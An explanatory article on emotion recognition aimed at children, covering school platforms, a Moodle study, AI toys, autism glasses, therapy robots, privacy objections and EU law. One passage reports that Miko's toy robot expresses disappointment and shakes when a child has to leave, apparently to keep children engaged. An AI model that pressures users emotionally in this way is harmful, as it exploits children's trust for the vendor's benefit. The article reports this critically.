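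Even if the 10% figure is right, the emotion labels may have contributed little. The platform also records how long pupils take over each question and tracks their marks, and slow or wrong answers are more direct signs that a pupil is struggling than a sad or angry face. It also targets gaps in pupils' knowledge and offers tests as games. Chu expected its benefits to outlast the pandemic because it creates and marks personalised work for him.

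Boredom and confusion are probably the emotions that matter most in a lesson, but they aren't among the usual six basic emotions. In 2022, Intel and Classroom Technologies, a US company whose software adds teaching tools to Zoom, were working on a system to tell teachers which pupils seemed bored, distracted or confused. It combined webcam images with information about each pupil's current task. The project drew attention for what it was meant to detect, rather than for any measured gain in learning.

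Schools may not know whether such tools work. In August 2026 the Hong Kong Future Economy Institute, a think tank, published a survey of more than 80 local schools. Some used over a dozen AI platforms, but very few had any way of tracking whether they worked, according to The Standard's *Think tank calls for AI data governance to unify fragmented use*. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how many of the schools use emotion recognition. European Union law has largely banned emotion recognition in schools since 2025.

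### The Moodle study

The most specific claim of an educational benefit comes from *Implementing federated learning for privacy-preserving emotion detection in educational environments* (Gutiérrez, Villegas-Ch and Luján-Mora, 2025). The researchers built emotion recognition into Moodle, a widely used online learning platform, and reported 87% precision, a 15% rise in participation and a 12% rise in grades. The participants were 150 students aged 18 to 25 at a university in Ecuador, so the study isn't evidence about children.

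The system analysed students' faces through their cameras, their voices through their microphones, and their written posts and answers. The models ran on the students' devices and sent only updated parameters to a central server, an arrangement called federated learning. The system sent students encouraging messages when it detected anxiety or stress, and showed teachers a summary of the class's emotions.

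The researchers reported results for six emotions. The table's second column gives the signal each emotion was supposed to come from. The last column shows how often two educational psychologists agreed with the software's labels when they reviewed a sample of 120.

| Emotion | Signal | Precision | Psychologists agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Face | 90% | 85% |
| Sadness | Face | 83% | 78% |
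| Stress | Voice | 85% | 77% |
| Motivation | Text | 87% | 84% |
| Frustration | Text | 80% | 73% |
| Anxiety | Text | 78% | 70% |

The six precision figures average 84%, below the 87% in the study's summary, perhaps because the 87% is weighted towards common emotions. Three of the six emotions came from students' writing, so the result is weaker evidence about faces and voices than readers might assume from the headline. The psychologists reviewed labels that the text model had already assigned, and people tend to accept a plausible label from a computer, as the volunteers in the Kokoro Sensor test did.

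The description of the training data also wrongly presents JAFFE, a well-known set of 213 photographs, as taken in uncontrolled conditions. The pictures are posed portraits of ten Japanese women. The researchers started the voice model from RAVDESS, the actors' recordings described earlier, but added other collections and trained it further on students' own data.

Gutiérrez and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing one semester before the system was introduced with one semester after. The average participation score rose from 67.5% to 77.6%, and the average grade from 71.2% to 79.7%. They applied no significance tests and acknowledge that the results don't establish causation, but in their conclusion they describe a "measurable impact on student outcomes".

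The 8.5-point rise in grades is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard deviation was 7.4 points before and 6.1 after, so with 150 students in each semester, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points (√(7.4²/150 + 6.1²/150)). It is unclear from the paper whether the figures cover only the 58 students who took part in the system's field test, but even if they do, the rise would be more than six standard errors and would easily have passed a significance test.

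The study had no comparison group, so anything else that changed between the two semesters could have raised the scores, such as different courses, easier exams or students getting used to studying partly online. Teachers also said that the stress reports helped them adjust workloads around the midterm exams, and a lighter workload can improve grades without anyone learning more. Students may post more in a forum simply because they know that someone is monitoring it.

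The study also reports that students whose main emotion was motivation averaged 85% in their grades, compared with 65% for frustrated students. Poor grades could easily have caused the frustration, since students who are failing a course have good reason to write frustrated posts. The design is also circular, because the system checked its labels against what students did next, including changes in their participation and grades, and used the results to decide when it needed adjusting. Such adjustments would make the system more likely to label students "motivated" if they participated and did well, whatever they felt.

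A better experiment would randomly assign classes to three versions of the platform. One would send messages based on detected emotions, one would send the same messages on a fixed schedule, and one would send none. The difference in results between the first two would measure the benefit of emotion recognition. The wider literature has similar gaps. In a systematic review, Vistorte (2024) is enthusiastic about using AI to assess emotions in education, but lists accuracy, privacy and validity across cultures as unsolved problems.

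### Toys that talk about feelings

A toy can respond to a child's feelings in two different ways. It can analyse the child's voice or face, which is emotion recognition, or it can turn speech into words and reply to what the child said. A chatbot that answers "I'm sad" with sympathy needs only the words. Advertising for "emotionally intelligent" toys rarely makes this distinction, and many news reports don't either.

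Gabbo, a screen-free soft toy made by the company Curio, is the most closely studied example. According to UNB's *Researchers warns AI toys for children can misread emotions*, it contains a voice-activated chatbot from OpenAI. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* presents a year-long project on such toys and children up to the age of five. The researchers filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. They also surveyed early-years staff and held workshops with staff and charity leaders.

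During one session, a three-year-old told the toy "I'm sad". It replied, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot," and suggested that they keep the fun going. The researchers worried this may have signalled to the child that the sadness was unimportant.

In this incident the toy misheard the child's words rather than misreading their tone, although the incident has become a standard example of AI misreading a child's emotions. According to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns* (2026), Gabbo heard "I'm sad" as "you're sad", which explains its cheerful reply. Recognising the speech of very young children is hard even for models trained on children's speech, as the previous section showed.

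In another session a five-year-old said "I love you", and Gabbo answered with a reminder to follow its guidelines. The toy seems to have heard the words correctly, but a safety rule written for adults produced the reply. Jenny Gibson, one of the study's leaders, told Dezeen that the toy shouldn't claim to love the child back. She suggested it could instead say that it is only a toy without feelings and ask for a hug.

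Gibson wants designers to think about how a toy could respond better to a child's "emotional tone", but emotion recognition might not have helped the sad three-year-old, whose utterance was only two words long. In the telephone study described earlier, even the best general model often misjudged adults' turns of that length, and it only had to detect frustration. A toy that acted on such guesses would miss some sad children and try to comfort others who were fine. Asking "Did you say you're sad?" would have been simpler and probably more reliable.

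The study didn't measure whether children benefited from Gabbo, and 14 children would have been too few to show a benefit. Most of the parents and educators believed AI toys could help children's communication skills. However, the University of Cambridge reports that Gabbo sometimes mistook a parent's voice for the child's, ignored interruptions and responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. Any language gain from talking to the toy would come from the conversation rather than from emotion labels.

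Other products are marketed in emotional terms but show little sign of emotion recognition. Sweekar, a recent device inspired by the Tamagotchi, is advertised as the "world's first emotionally intelligent" AI pet. The two features Dezeen mentions, growing over time and progressing from baby-like sounds to fluent speech, don't require it to detect how its owner feels.

In Hong Kong, several schools in the Tai Po district have taken part in a 2026 project, led by two local universities, with an "emotional support robot" called Loving Baby. The Education University of Hong Kong's *Harnessing Collective Social Efforts to Promote Emotional Well-being in Schools* (2026) describes activities in which the robot sang, danced, changed its face and played rock-paper-scissors, and the pupils designed clothes for it. Teachers observed that pupils were more willing to share their feelings. They may well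 be right, but a singing robot and a craft session could explain the change without any emotion recognition, and the project's account includes no measurements.

This could change quickly, because a toy that already sends the child's voice to a general audio model needs only one extra instruction to judge the child's tone. Buyers could not easily tell, since the toy would look and sound the same.

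### Glasses that label other people's faces

Superpower Glass was designed to help autistic children learn to recognise emotions and look at faces. It ran on Google Glass, which are glasses with a small display and a camera. When a parent or therapist made an expression, an emoji appeared in the child's view and a voice named the emotion. MobiHealthNews' *Stanford Medicine licenses Google Glass-based autism tech to Cognoa* reports that the software distinguished eight emotions. The device also had a microphone and a motion tracker. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Examining the Efficacy of a Mobile Therapy for Children With Autism* reports that these were used to analyse how the child behaved with other people.

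The glasses labelled adults' expressions, so the errors that face software makes on children matter little here. The adults also had a reason to make their expressions obvious, and posed expressions are the easiest to classify.

An earlier home study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, followed 14 families without a control group. The children's scores on a questionnaire about social difficulties improved, and 12 families noticed more eye contact. Families had the glasses for 4 to 19 weeks, and the improvement was unrelated to how long they had them. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the system worked equally well for everyone. It could also mean that the glasses didn't cause the improvement, but 14 families are too few to tell which is right.

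The randomised trial was much stronger. Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019) reports that Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford University enrolled 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12. All continued to receive applied behaviour analysis, a common therapy for autism. The researchers randomly assigned 40 of them to use the glasses as well, in four 20-minute sessions a week for six weeks, a total of eight hours.

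The trial had four main outcomes, so the researchers required a p-value below 0.0125 (0.05 divided by 4) for each. Only the socialisation score on the Vineland scales, which measure everyday skills from parents' reports, met that standard. The children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others (p = 0.005), which is about a third of the scale's standard deviation of 15 in the general population. The published uncertainty is compatible with a true effect of about 1.4 to 7.8 points. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism* notes that the gain was comparable to that from standard therapy, which is respectable for so few hours.

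The Transmitter's *Tech firm’s ‘Superpower Glass’ for autism not so super, experts say* reports that the improvement had disappeared six weeks after treatment ended. Of the original 71 children, 35 dropped out, 19 before the end of treatment and 16 before the end of the follow-up. Children in the treatment group used the glasses for only about half the recommended time on average. The one positive result depended on reports from parents, who knew whether their child had the glasses. Jonathan Green, a child psychiatrist at the University of Manchester, called the study "science's use as a marketing exercise".

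The other three outcomes are the most useful clue to whether the labels helped. Two of them were tests of emotion recognition, the skill the labels were supposed to teach. The children with glasses scored better on both, but not significantly, so a larger trial might have found a small effect. But if the labels had caused the social improvement by teaching children to read faces, the clearest gains should have appeared on those tests.

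The games could also explain the gain. Physician's Weekly describes one in which a parent acts out an emotion for the child to guess, and another in which the child gives clues until someone else acts out the right one. The control families received neither the glasses nor a substitute activity, so the trial could not separate the effect of the emotion recognition from the effects of regular, structured play with a parent and an exciting gadget. Playing the same games with ordinary picture cards might have produced the same gain.

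Connie Kasari, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that the labels address the right problem. She told The Transmitter that most autistic children can recognise emotions but have difficulty using the context to work out what to do next. A child who sees an emoji for "angry" still has to work out why the person is angry and whether to apologise.

Stanford licensed the technology exclusively to Cognoa, a company founded by Dennis Wall, the Stanford researcher who led the project. In 2019 Cognoa announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had given the therapy "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the agency's review but does not mean the agency has found that the treatment works. *A Review of and Roadmap for Data Science and Machine Learning* later described it as one of two AI therapies for autistic children that had moved beyond the laboratory. Google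 stopped selling Google Glass in 2023, so anyone offering the therapy in 2026 would need different hardware and, ideally, a new trial.

### Therapy robots

Some robots infer emotions from children's faces and voices. *Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing* (Faria, Godkin and da Silva Ayrosa, 2025) describes a pilot study with NAO, a small humanoid robot often used in research. Software classified the children's facial expressions and tone of voice, and the robot responded to negative emotions by trying to cheer the child up.

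The live system was 85% accurate on faces and 83% on speech, compared with 92% and 98% for the researchers' best method in offline tests on existing datasets. Faria and colleagues also report that the robot moved children from negative emotions to neutral or positive ones in most cases, which they consider a contribution to emotional regulation.

That kind of result can appear even if the robot has no effect. Suppose a child is calm throughout, and the software wrongly labels the child's emotion as negative 15% of the time, at random. If the robot tells a joke after each negative label, the next label will be neutral or positive 85% of the time, so the robot will seem to have cheered up a child who was never upset. Real errors tend to persist longer, which would lower that figure, but real bad moods also pass by themselves. A fair test would have the robot respond to a random half of the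 negative labels, and people who couldn't tell which half would judge the child's mood afterwards.

Researchers working on therapy robots often aim only to build the recogniser. The study with the robot Kaspar, for example, measured how often a model agreed with three students, but not whether a child would learn more from a robot that used it. Even a successful trial comparing a robot with ordinary therapy would not show that the recogniser helped, because children may respond to the robot's novelty, patience or predictable behaviour.

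### Measuring infants for research

Developmental psychologists use software to measure infants' facial expressions in experiments. The benefit is to research, since the child receives no treatment and nobody acts on an individual label. Coding video by hand is slow and requires trained people, while software applies the same rule to every frame.

Here too, the emotion label is often less useful, since single facial movements matched the human coders better than Baby FaceReader's overall score did. Researchers who only need to know whether a baby smiled more at one sound than another can count lip movements without deciding whether the baby was happy.

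Software with a fairly high error rate can still be useful for this work. If it misses a third of all smiles in both conditions of an experiment, it will still count more smiles in the condition that had more. Errors become a problem when they affect one condition more than the other. Suppose that babies babble more when they hear a familiar voice, and that the software mistakes open mouths for surprise, as the face models did with older children. The experiment would then seem to show that familiar voices surprise babies. Researchers can catch this by having people code a sample of videos from each condition, which takes far less time than coding them all.

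## Why do people object to monitoring children's emotions?

Critics worry about wrong labels, but most of their objections would remain even if the software never made a mistake. A correct label can do harm by revealing something a child had decided to keep quiet. Critics also ask who agreed to the monitoring, how it affects children who know about it, and where the data goes.

In the most detailed study of these worries, *Emotional artificial intelligence in children's toys and devices*, McStay and Rosner (2021) interviewed 13 specialists from industry, universities, medicine and campaign groups, then surveyed 1,000 British parents. All the specialists had reservations about emotion-sensing toys, although several could imagine good uses. Their main complaint was "generational unfairness", McStay and Rosner's term for adults building up data about children's lives while the children have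 little say in it.

### Wrong labels

An emotion label can affect a child when an adult acts on it. A teacher might reprimand a pupil whom the software labels angry, or send one it labels sad to a counsellor, and a child who was only squinting would find it hard to dispute the label. Josh Golin, of the US pressure group now called Fairplay, told McStay and Rosner that a device that advises parents on calming their child could leave behind a profile that marks the child as "prone to tantrums".

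The clearest examples of harm come from related software. Programs that watch students during remote exams have mistaken innocent behaviour for cheating and led to unfair accusations (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026, *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*). Similar errors seem likely with emotion labels, because face models often mistake a child's open mouth for surprise.

Supporters can fairly reply that people misread children too. Untrained students misjudged about a third of the posed expressions in the CAFE photographs, and mood and favouritism can affect teachers' judgment. Software at least applies the same rule to everyone, and a teacher can check its label before acting on it.

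The value of a human check depends on what the checker knows. A teacher who asks a pupil how things are going can correct the software. Someone who reviews the same two-second clip with the label already attached will probably agree with the label, as the volunteers in the Kokoro Sensor study tended to. Checking also takes time, and when staff are looking for something rare, such as distress, most of the alarms they check will be false. Unlike a teacher, who may learn from misjudging a pupil, a fixed model will make the same mistake about the same face in every lesson.

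The stakes are highest if the software reports to the authorities. McStay and Rosner asked parents whether companies that make emotion-sensing toys have a duty to report signs of abuse, self-harm or severe distress, and 54% agreed. Because abuse is rare, most reports could be false alarms even if the software seldom made mistakes, and checking a false alarm would mean a social worker questioning a family that had done nothing wrong.

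### Private feelings

Suppose a 12-year-old's parents are separating and she has decided not to tell anyone at school. Software that correctly labels her sad every morning takes that decision away from her. Golin made this objection to McStay and Rosner, saying that "your own feelings and emotions are no longer yours to share".

The objection to monitoring children's emotions has to rest on what software adds, because reading a child's face can't be wrong in itself. Teachers and parents do it all the time, and children benefit when they do. A good teacher would probably notice a pupil's mood and talk to them privately. *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) argues that knowing how pupils feel helps teachers teach better, and teachers seem to want to know. *AI-Based Facial Emotion Recognition Solutions for Education* (2023) includes a small survey of 80 teachers in Japan, Romania and Zambia,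 of whom only three said they had no interest in how students felt about a lesson.

Monitoring software adds a record to what a teacher already notices. When a teacher glances at a child, only the teacher forms an impression, and the teacher knows the child and may forget what they saw. A record lets people who weren't in the room judge the child. Hanwang Education, a Chinese company, sells a classroom camera system with an app that gives teachers and parents weekly figures for each pupil. Sixth Tone's *Camera Above the Classroom* describes a boy who was recorded as focusing for 94.08% of his class time, against an average of 84.64% for his grade. Hanwang's software classifies behaviour, such as listening or sleeping, but the same app could report moods if it used an emotion recogniser.

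The scale of monitoring also matters. Hanwang's camera photographs the class once a second, or 2,400 times in a 40-minute lesson. At six lessons a day and 190 school days a year, that would come to about 2.7 million observations of each pupil. No teacher watches one child that closely, and having so many observations makes new inferences possible. One sad-looking frame means very little, but a pupil who looks sad on most Mondays, after weekends with one parent, has revealed something about home.

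Schools also keep records for a long time. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* reports that England's National Pupil Database has kept named records indefinitely since 2002. Some schools were allowed to guess a pupil's ethnicity if the parents hadn't given it, which shows how a guess can end up in a lasting record, though this one wasn't about emotion. Stephen Balkam, of the US-based Family Online Safety Institute, told McStay and Rosner he feared that emotional tracking would continue into adulthood and reach universities, healthcare providers and employers. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician, argued that only the child, the family and others who can understand these parts of growing up should remember them.

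Comparing emotion recognition software to a teacher's glance works best when the software gives the teacher a momentary prompt and stores nothing. The comparison gets weaker the more the data is copied and the longer it is kept. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* (2019) applies the golden rule and concludes that nobody should support emotion recognition in classrooms. Teachers may have to consider how they would feel about being monitored themselves, since VICE reported that the Hangzhou school with the Hikvision cameras would also use the data to assess their performance.

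### Agreeing on a child's behalf

Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing had a Hanwang camera above the blackboard but had not told its 3,300 students what the camera did. One student found out in September 2018 from a photograph on social media. A teacher told Sixth Tone that the school would inform parents eventually but was waiting to avoid obstruction from reluctant families. Hanwang's general manager said schools couldn't use the system without students' consent, but one of his technicians said the company could only suggest that schools ask for it.

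Properly asking parents for consent would end the secrecy, but they would still be making a decision that affects their child. Parents already do this when they agree to vaccinations and operations, and few people think a four-year-old should be able to refuse. Most people accept this because the parents roughly understand the choice, the child stands to benefit, and the parents could say no.

Emotion monitoring does poorly by those standards. The benefit is mostly unproven, as the previous section showed, and 42% of parents in McStay and Rosner's survey said they wouldn't know what to do with information about their child's emotions. Radesky worried that worn-out parents would be easily persuaded to buy a device that promised to predict tantrums. Golin doubted that consent means much if parents give it while installing the app, when the child is already excited about the toy.

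One remedy is to tell parents before they buy. McStay and Rosner asked parents to rank seven ways of learning what a toy collects, and 30% ranked a notice on the box first, more than any other option. Valerie Verdoodt, who researches children's rights and data protection law, liked the idea of starting to inform parents in the shop but doubted there would be time to give all the information the law requires.

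Refusing monitoring is hardest where one camera films a whole class, because the software might have to recognise a pupil's face in order to ignore it. A child whose parents reject a platform that everyone else uses for homework could also miss out on any help it gives, which Han and colleagues list as a fairness problem. Visitors have even less say. Under Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), people who buy the company's talking robot for children are responsible for warning others that it may detect their faces or voices, so a friend who comes to play depends on the buyers having read the policy.

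Permission given for a five-year-old also stays in effect after she grows up. In a letter to Bondu, which sells a talking toy, US Senator Hassan (2026) asked whether adults who had used the toy as children could get their data deleted.

### Performing for the camera

The Hangzhou school displayed each pupil's score on a screen in the classroom. One pupil told Sixth Tone that he and his classmates no longer dared to nap or even yawn. He said they spent lessons concentrating on staying awake, then collapsed on their desks during breaks. Hanwang's manager told the reporter that students hate the system. At a school in Chifeng, in northern China, students unplugged the company's cameras before their final exams.

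These accounts come from a handful of people, and pupils with complaints were probably more willing to talk. But they fit a wider pattern. *Smart technology in the classroom* (2020), a review, found that students under various kinds of school surveillance, including fingerprint scanners and security cameras, had reported alienation, paranoia and a prison-like atmosphere.

Schools can reply that a teacher's presence changes behaviour too, and that they want pupils to stay awake. The Hangzhou principal compared the system to an assistant for the teacher and claimed that it captured students in their most natural state. It's hard to defend the system for changing behaviour while also claiming that it captures natural behaviour, because pupils who are suppressing yawns are not behaving naturally. Staying awake all lesson also doesn't show that they are learning more.

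Critics also predict that children will learn to make whichever expressions score well. *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond* warned in 2019 that students might fake expressions, and Han and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that uncomfortable students may pander to a system or deceive it. There is little direct evidence that monitored children fake emotions, since the Chinese pupils talked about yawning and sleeping. But children already do this in other settings, as the girl with the birthday jumper did when she tried to look pleased for her grandmother.

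If faking became common, the labels would reveal little about how pupils feel. Suppose 20 pupils in a class of 40 are enjoying the lesson. Twelve of them smile, and so do four of the others, so a smile indicates enjoyment 75% of the time (12 of 16). If the school then gives points for looking happy, 18 of the pupils enjoying the lesson might smile, along with 16 of the others. A smile would then indicate enjoyment only 53% of the time (18 of 34), hardly better than a guess, even if the software detected every smile correctly.

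Jag Minhas, of the emotion-sensing company Sensing-Feeling, feared that young children might grow up with "a very confined set of personalities" because, unlike adults, they can't switch off a device or dispute its short list of emotions. This is speculation, and it would take many years to test.

The best controlled evidence comes from adults. Han and colleagues showed 132 Australian university students videos of imaginary study software. Some versions tracked the student's gaze to detect attention, some detected emotions from the face, and some did no sensing. The students valued help aimed at their needs but responded negatively to both kinds of monitoring. They also preferred hints from the software to a visit from the teacher, partly because they wanted control over their own learning and found the idea of a visit embarrassing. The students watched videos rather than using the software,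 and schoolchildren may react differently, although embarrassment in front of classmates probably matters at least as much to a 13-year-old as to a 20-year-old.

### Holding attention and selling

A toy that detects boredom can change the game to keep the child playing, and one that detects sadness can offer comfort or try to sell a subscription. Ben Bland, of the emotion analytics company Sensum, told McStay and Rosner that data on negative emotions would be the most valuable because "people spend more when depressed". Radesky added that children have limited awareness of their own emotions and of how companies collect data, which makes it hard for them to notice what is happening.

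Young children may also trust a talking toy more than they should. Fairplay's *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) urged families not to buy AI toys, which it described as designed to communicate like a trusted friend. Robbie Torney, of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, told CapRadio that magical thinking about ordinary toys is normal and healthy for children aged five and under, but that an AI toy's responses don't represent how a real interaction works.

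Some products already use children's attachment to keep them playing or to get their parents to keep paying. Common Sense Media's risk assessment (2026) describes toys that their makers promote as always-available companions but that allow only 30 free hours a month. The consumer group PIRG found that Miko's robot sometimes expressed disappointment, and even shook, when a user had to leave. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal raised this with the company in a letter (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

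A robot can act hurt without detecting how a child feels, but emotion recognition would let a company find out which plea works on which child. This is the more serious concern, though it is still a prediction, and there is no published case of a toy company doing it.

It is unclear what Miko does with emotional data. A Miko brochure advertises "Emotion Detection" and a robot that remembers the child's moods. The privacy policy lets the company collect a user's face, voice and "emotional states", and keep biometric data for up to three years after the last use. It limits the use of biometric data to identifying users and letting them log in, though a mood doesn't help identify anyone. It also rules out using biometric data for advertising unless a parent separately opts in. In February 2026 the senators asked what "emotional states" meant, and the phrase was still in the policy Miko updated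 on 30 March. The policy also lets the company transfer users' information to a buyer if the business is sold.

The best reply is that influencing a child's emotions can be good for the child. Amelia Vance, of the Future of Privacy Forum, suggested to McStay and Rosner that a conversational toy might help children learn to calm down, though she also feared that technologies for influencing emotions were going beyond nudging into manipulation. The same software could help children or manipulate them, so protecting them requires limits on what a company may do with the data. Verdoodt wanted makers of emotional toys to collect as little data as possible and not sell it. Such limits would answer much of this objection, provided that someone outside the company can check that it follows them.

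### Leaks

In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker (2026) recounts how he and a friend used ordinary Google accounts to sign in to the administration panel of the toy company Bondu in January 2026. They could see every conversation transcript, along with children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, and the goals their parents had set for them. Hassan put the number of exposed transcripts at more than 50,000 and noted that Bondu markets the toy for ages three to nine. She warned that identity thieves target children, and that private chats could help someone commit crimes against them.

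Bondu took the panel offline within ten minutes of receiving the report and fixed the other flaws by the next day. Its logs showed no unauthorised access except by the researchers. It automatically deleted audio recordings after a set period, so strangers could have read what the children said but could not have listened to every recording.

A month later, staff working for Blackburn and Blumenthal recorded the network traffic of a Miko 3 robot and found that anyone could download what appeared to be all of the robot's spoken replies, covering thousands of conversations since December 2025. The files held only the robot's side, but these replies often included names and details of the conversation, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*. Miko removed the files after the senators wrote to the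 company.

The apps for such toys also collect data. Amir (2026), in *Experts warns AI toy apps for kids are tracking users*, reports on a test of ten AI toy apps by the security publication Cybernews, which found trackers in seven. Half of the permissions the apps declared were "dangerous", Android's technical term for permissions that give access to private data or sensors, such as the microphone, so the label doesn't prove misuse. The Mozilla Foundation (2025) hired the consultancy 7ASecurity to try to hack ten popular smart toys. The consultants found widespread weaknesses that could let outsiders spy on families or manipulate what children hear or see.

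The published accounts of the Bondu and Miko leaks don't mention emotion labels. A leak of emotional records would be worse in one respect, because a child can't change her face or her history of bad moods the way she can change a password.

Companies can reduce the risk by processing recordings on the device, so that there is no central store of faces and voices to steal. Moxie, a robot made by Embodied, did this. Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot* explains that it turned pictures of the child into "Facial Expression Datapoints" and deleted the originals, but the datapoints still left the robot. Someone who stole them couldn't see the child but might learn how often she had looked unhappy. The Moodle system in Ecuador also ran its models on students' devices, but teachers still received a summary of the class's emotions.

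A stricter design could also delete the label as soon as the toy had responded to it. That would remove most of the permanent record and most of what a thief could steal. But the toy would still judge the child's feelings, and parents would have to trust the company to delete the label unless they could inspect the toy's network traffic, as the senators' staff did.

### The case for using it

The case for emotion recognition is strongest where a child needs help and can't or won't ask. *The influence of emotional artificial intelligence and digital toys on child development*, by the children's rights organisation Humanium, mentions toys that identify developing mental health problems, but Humanium considers the concerns about such toys overwhelming. Eva Lievens, an expert in European children's rights law, told McStay and Rosner that a toy might improve the wellbeing of lonely children in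 hospital. Sonia Livingstone, who directs research on children's digital rights, said part of her just wanted to say "Stop!", but that health was probably the best case for these uses.

Failing to notice a distressed child is also a harm, which critics overlook if they count only false alarms. Hanwang's manager similarly told Sixth Tone that teachers pay most attention to the smartest and naughtiest pupils, so the average ones go unnoticed. Others distrust this reasoning. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that educational technology collects data on students under the guise of care, and Hanwang's product is called the Class Care System. The principal at Niulanshan thought it wasn't very useful, since a teacher can already see who is asleep.

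Distress detection is justified only if it works better than cheaper ways of noticing that a child is distressed. A school could ask every pupil each week how they are, which needs no camera and lets pupils choose what to disclose. None of the school products described earlier has been shown to find distressed children whom adults had missed.

Objections to using emotion recognition with autistic children depend on whose face the software labels. Superpower Glass labelled the expressions of parents and therapists, who could consent for themselves, but its microphone and motion tracker also recorded the child's behaviour. A robot that interprets an autistic child's own face raises all the usual objections, and its errors are likely to be worse.

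The privacy objection is much weaker for children who can't speak. They haven't chosen to keep their feelings to themselves, and a recogniser that worked could help a new carer understand that a particular sound means frustration. But a wrong label does more harm because the child can't correct it, and even the best specialised model described earlier would get about half of such labels wrong. A sensible system would leave the recordings with the family, and carers would treat each label as a guess to test, for example by offering a break and seeing whether the sound stops.

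### What parents and children say

McStay and Rosner surveyed UK parents online in February 2020, using a sample chosen to be representative. The table combines strong and mild answers and omits parents who were neutral or didn't know.

| Question or statement | Comfortable or agree | Uncomfortable or disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-connected toys that process data about a child's emotions | 30% | 48% |
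| A wearable that reports the child's emotions to the parent | 43% | 37% |
| The wearable would help me with my parenting | 43% | 29% |
| It would help me bond with my children and understand them | 43% | 30% |
| It is intrusive | 59% | 14% |
| I would be concerned about who has access to the data | 80% | 8% |

Parents were more comfortable with the wearable than with the toy, perhaps because the question made clear that they would receive the information. Many also had mixed views. Since 80% were concerned about access and 43% expected help with parenting, at least 23% must have held both views. McStay and Rosner suggest that parents want to do the right thing and feel conflicted. They hadn't explained the technology or its doubtful accuracy to the parents, so support might have been lower among people who knew more.

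Recent polls cover AI toys in general. SSRS's *How parents view AI-enabled toys for young children* describes a December 2025 survey for Common Sense Media of 1,004 US parents of children aged eight or under. Common Sense Media reports that 83% were at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information and 80% about hacking and other security risks. More than half didn't want such toys to act as friends or give emotional comfort, but nearly one in five did.

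Many parents buy AI toys despite their worries. The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reports a British Standards Institution poll in which 50% of children aged 16 and under had at least one AI toy or learning device, a category that includes smart tablets. In the same poll, 75% of parents worried about data and unwanted content, yet 54% would let a child play with an AI toy unsupervised.

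Teachers, who would be using this software on other people's children, are divided too. In the survey of 80 teachers, 34 said that as parents they would not agree to software monitoring their child's face in class. The sample is too small and mixed to represent teachers in any country.

The evidence is weakest on children's own views. It comes mostly from interviews, such as Sixth Tone's with a dozen students, and adults answer the surveys on children's behalf. Verdoodt argued that children have a right to be heard while companies are still designing toys that recognize emotions. Schools would learn more from a representative survey of pupils who have had cameras in their classrooms than from another poll of parents.

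### Which objections would better software answer?

| Objection | If the software became much more accurate |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Mostly disappears, if the software is accurate for each child and about feelings |
| Private feelings | Gets worse, because each label reveals more |
| Consent | Stays, though parents would have a clearer benefit to weigh |
| Performing for the camera | Stays, or gets worse if children feel they can hide nothing |
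| Manipulation | Gets worse, because a seller would know better when to act |
| Leaks | Stay just as likely, and expose more |

Higher scores on the usual tests alone wouldn't settle even the objection about wrong labels, because the software would still label a child "happy" who smiles while feeling miserable.

The usual ways of improving accuracy require more data about children, such as labelled photographs from each school. Minhas expected reliable emotion detection to need several signals at once, and McStay and Rosner point out that this widens the surveillance. A company that tries to reduce wrong labels may therefore strengthen the objections about privacy and leaks.

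Emotion recognition can invade a child's privacy even when it is wrong. If a teacher believes a false label, the child has to deal with questions about a feeling she didn't have, and may have to reveal what she really feels to correct the mistake.

Students in the study by Han and colleagues compared six ethical concerns in pairs and ranked autonomy and privacy first, followed by transparency, accuracy, fairness and benefit to learning. Han and colleagues recommend less intrusive sensing, help that students trigger themselves, and a private way for students to respond before a teacher steps in. Software that works only when a child presses a button would answer much of the objections about consent and being watched, even if it were no more accurate than today's systems. But it would miss children who never press the button, and they may be the ones supporters of distress detection most want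 to find.

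## What does the law allow?

In the European Union (EU), schools may not use software that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices. A toy that does the same at home is legal, and the strictest rules for it don't start until December 2027. The United States has no federal equivalent of the school ban. Privacy laws there and elsewhere often protect faces and voices as a means of identifying people, so it is less clear that they protect guesses about mood.

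The EU's rules are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act covers emotion recognition only briefly, and most of the detail comes from guidelines by the European Commission, the EU's executive. These guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), biometric data includes faces, voices, gestures, posture, heartbeat and typing rhythm. Under the EU's general data protection law (GDPR), data counts as biometric only if it can identify someone or confirm their identity. The AI Act has no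 such condition, so it covers a camera that scores the mood of a face without identifying the person.

The ban doesn't cover analysing what someone writes, because the content of a text isn't biometric data. If a European university installed the Moodle system from Ecuador, the models that detect happiness in faces and stress in voices would be illegal. The model that detects frustration and anxiety in students' posts wouldn't be covered by the ban, although a student might find it just as intrusive.

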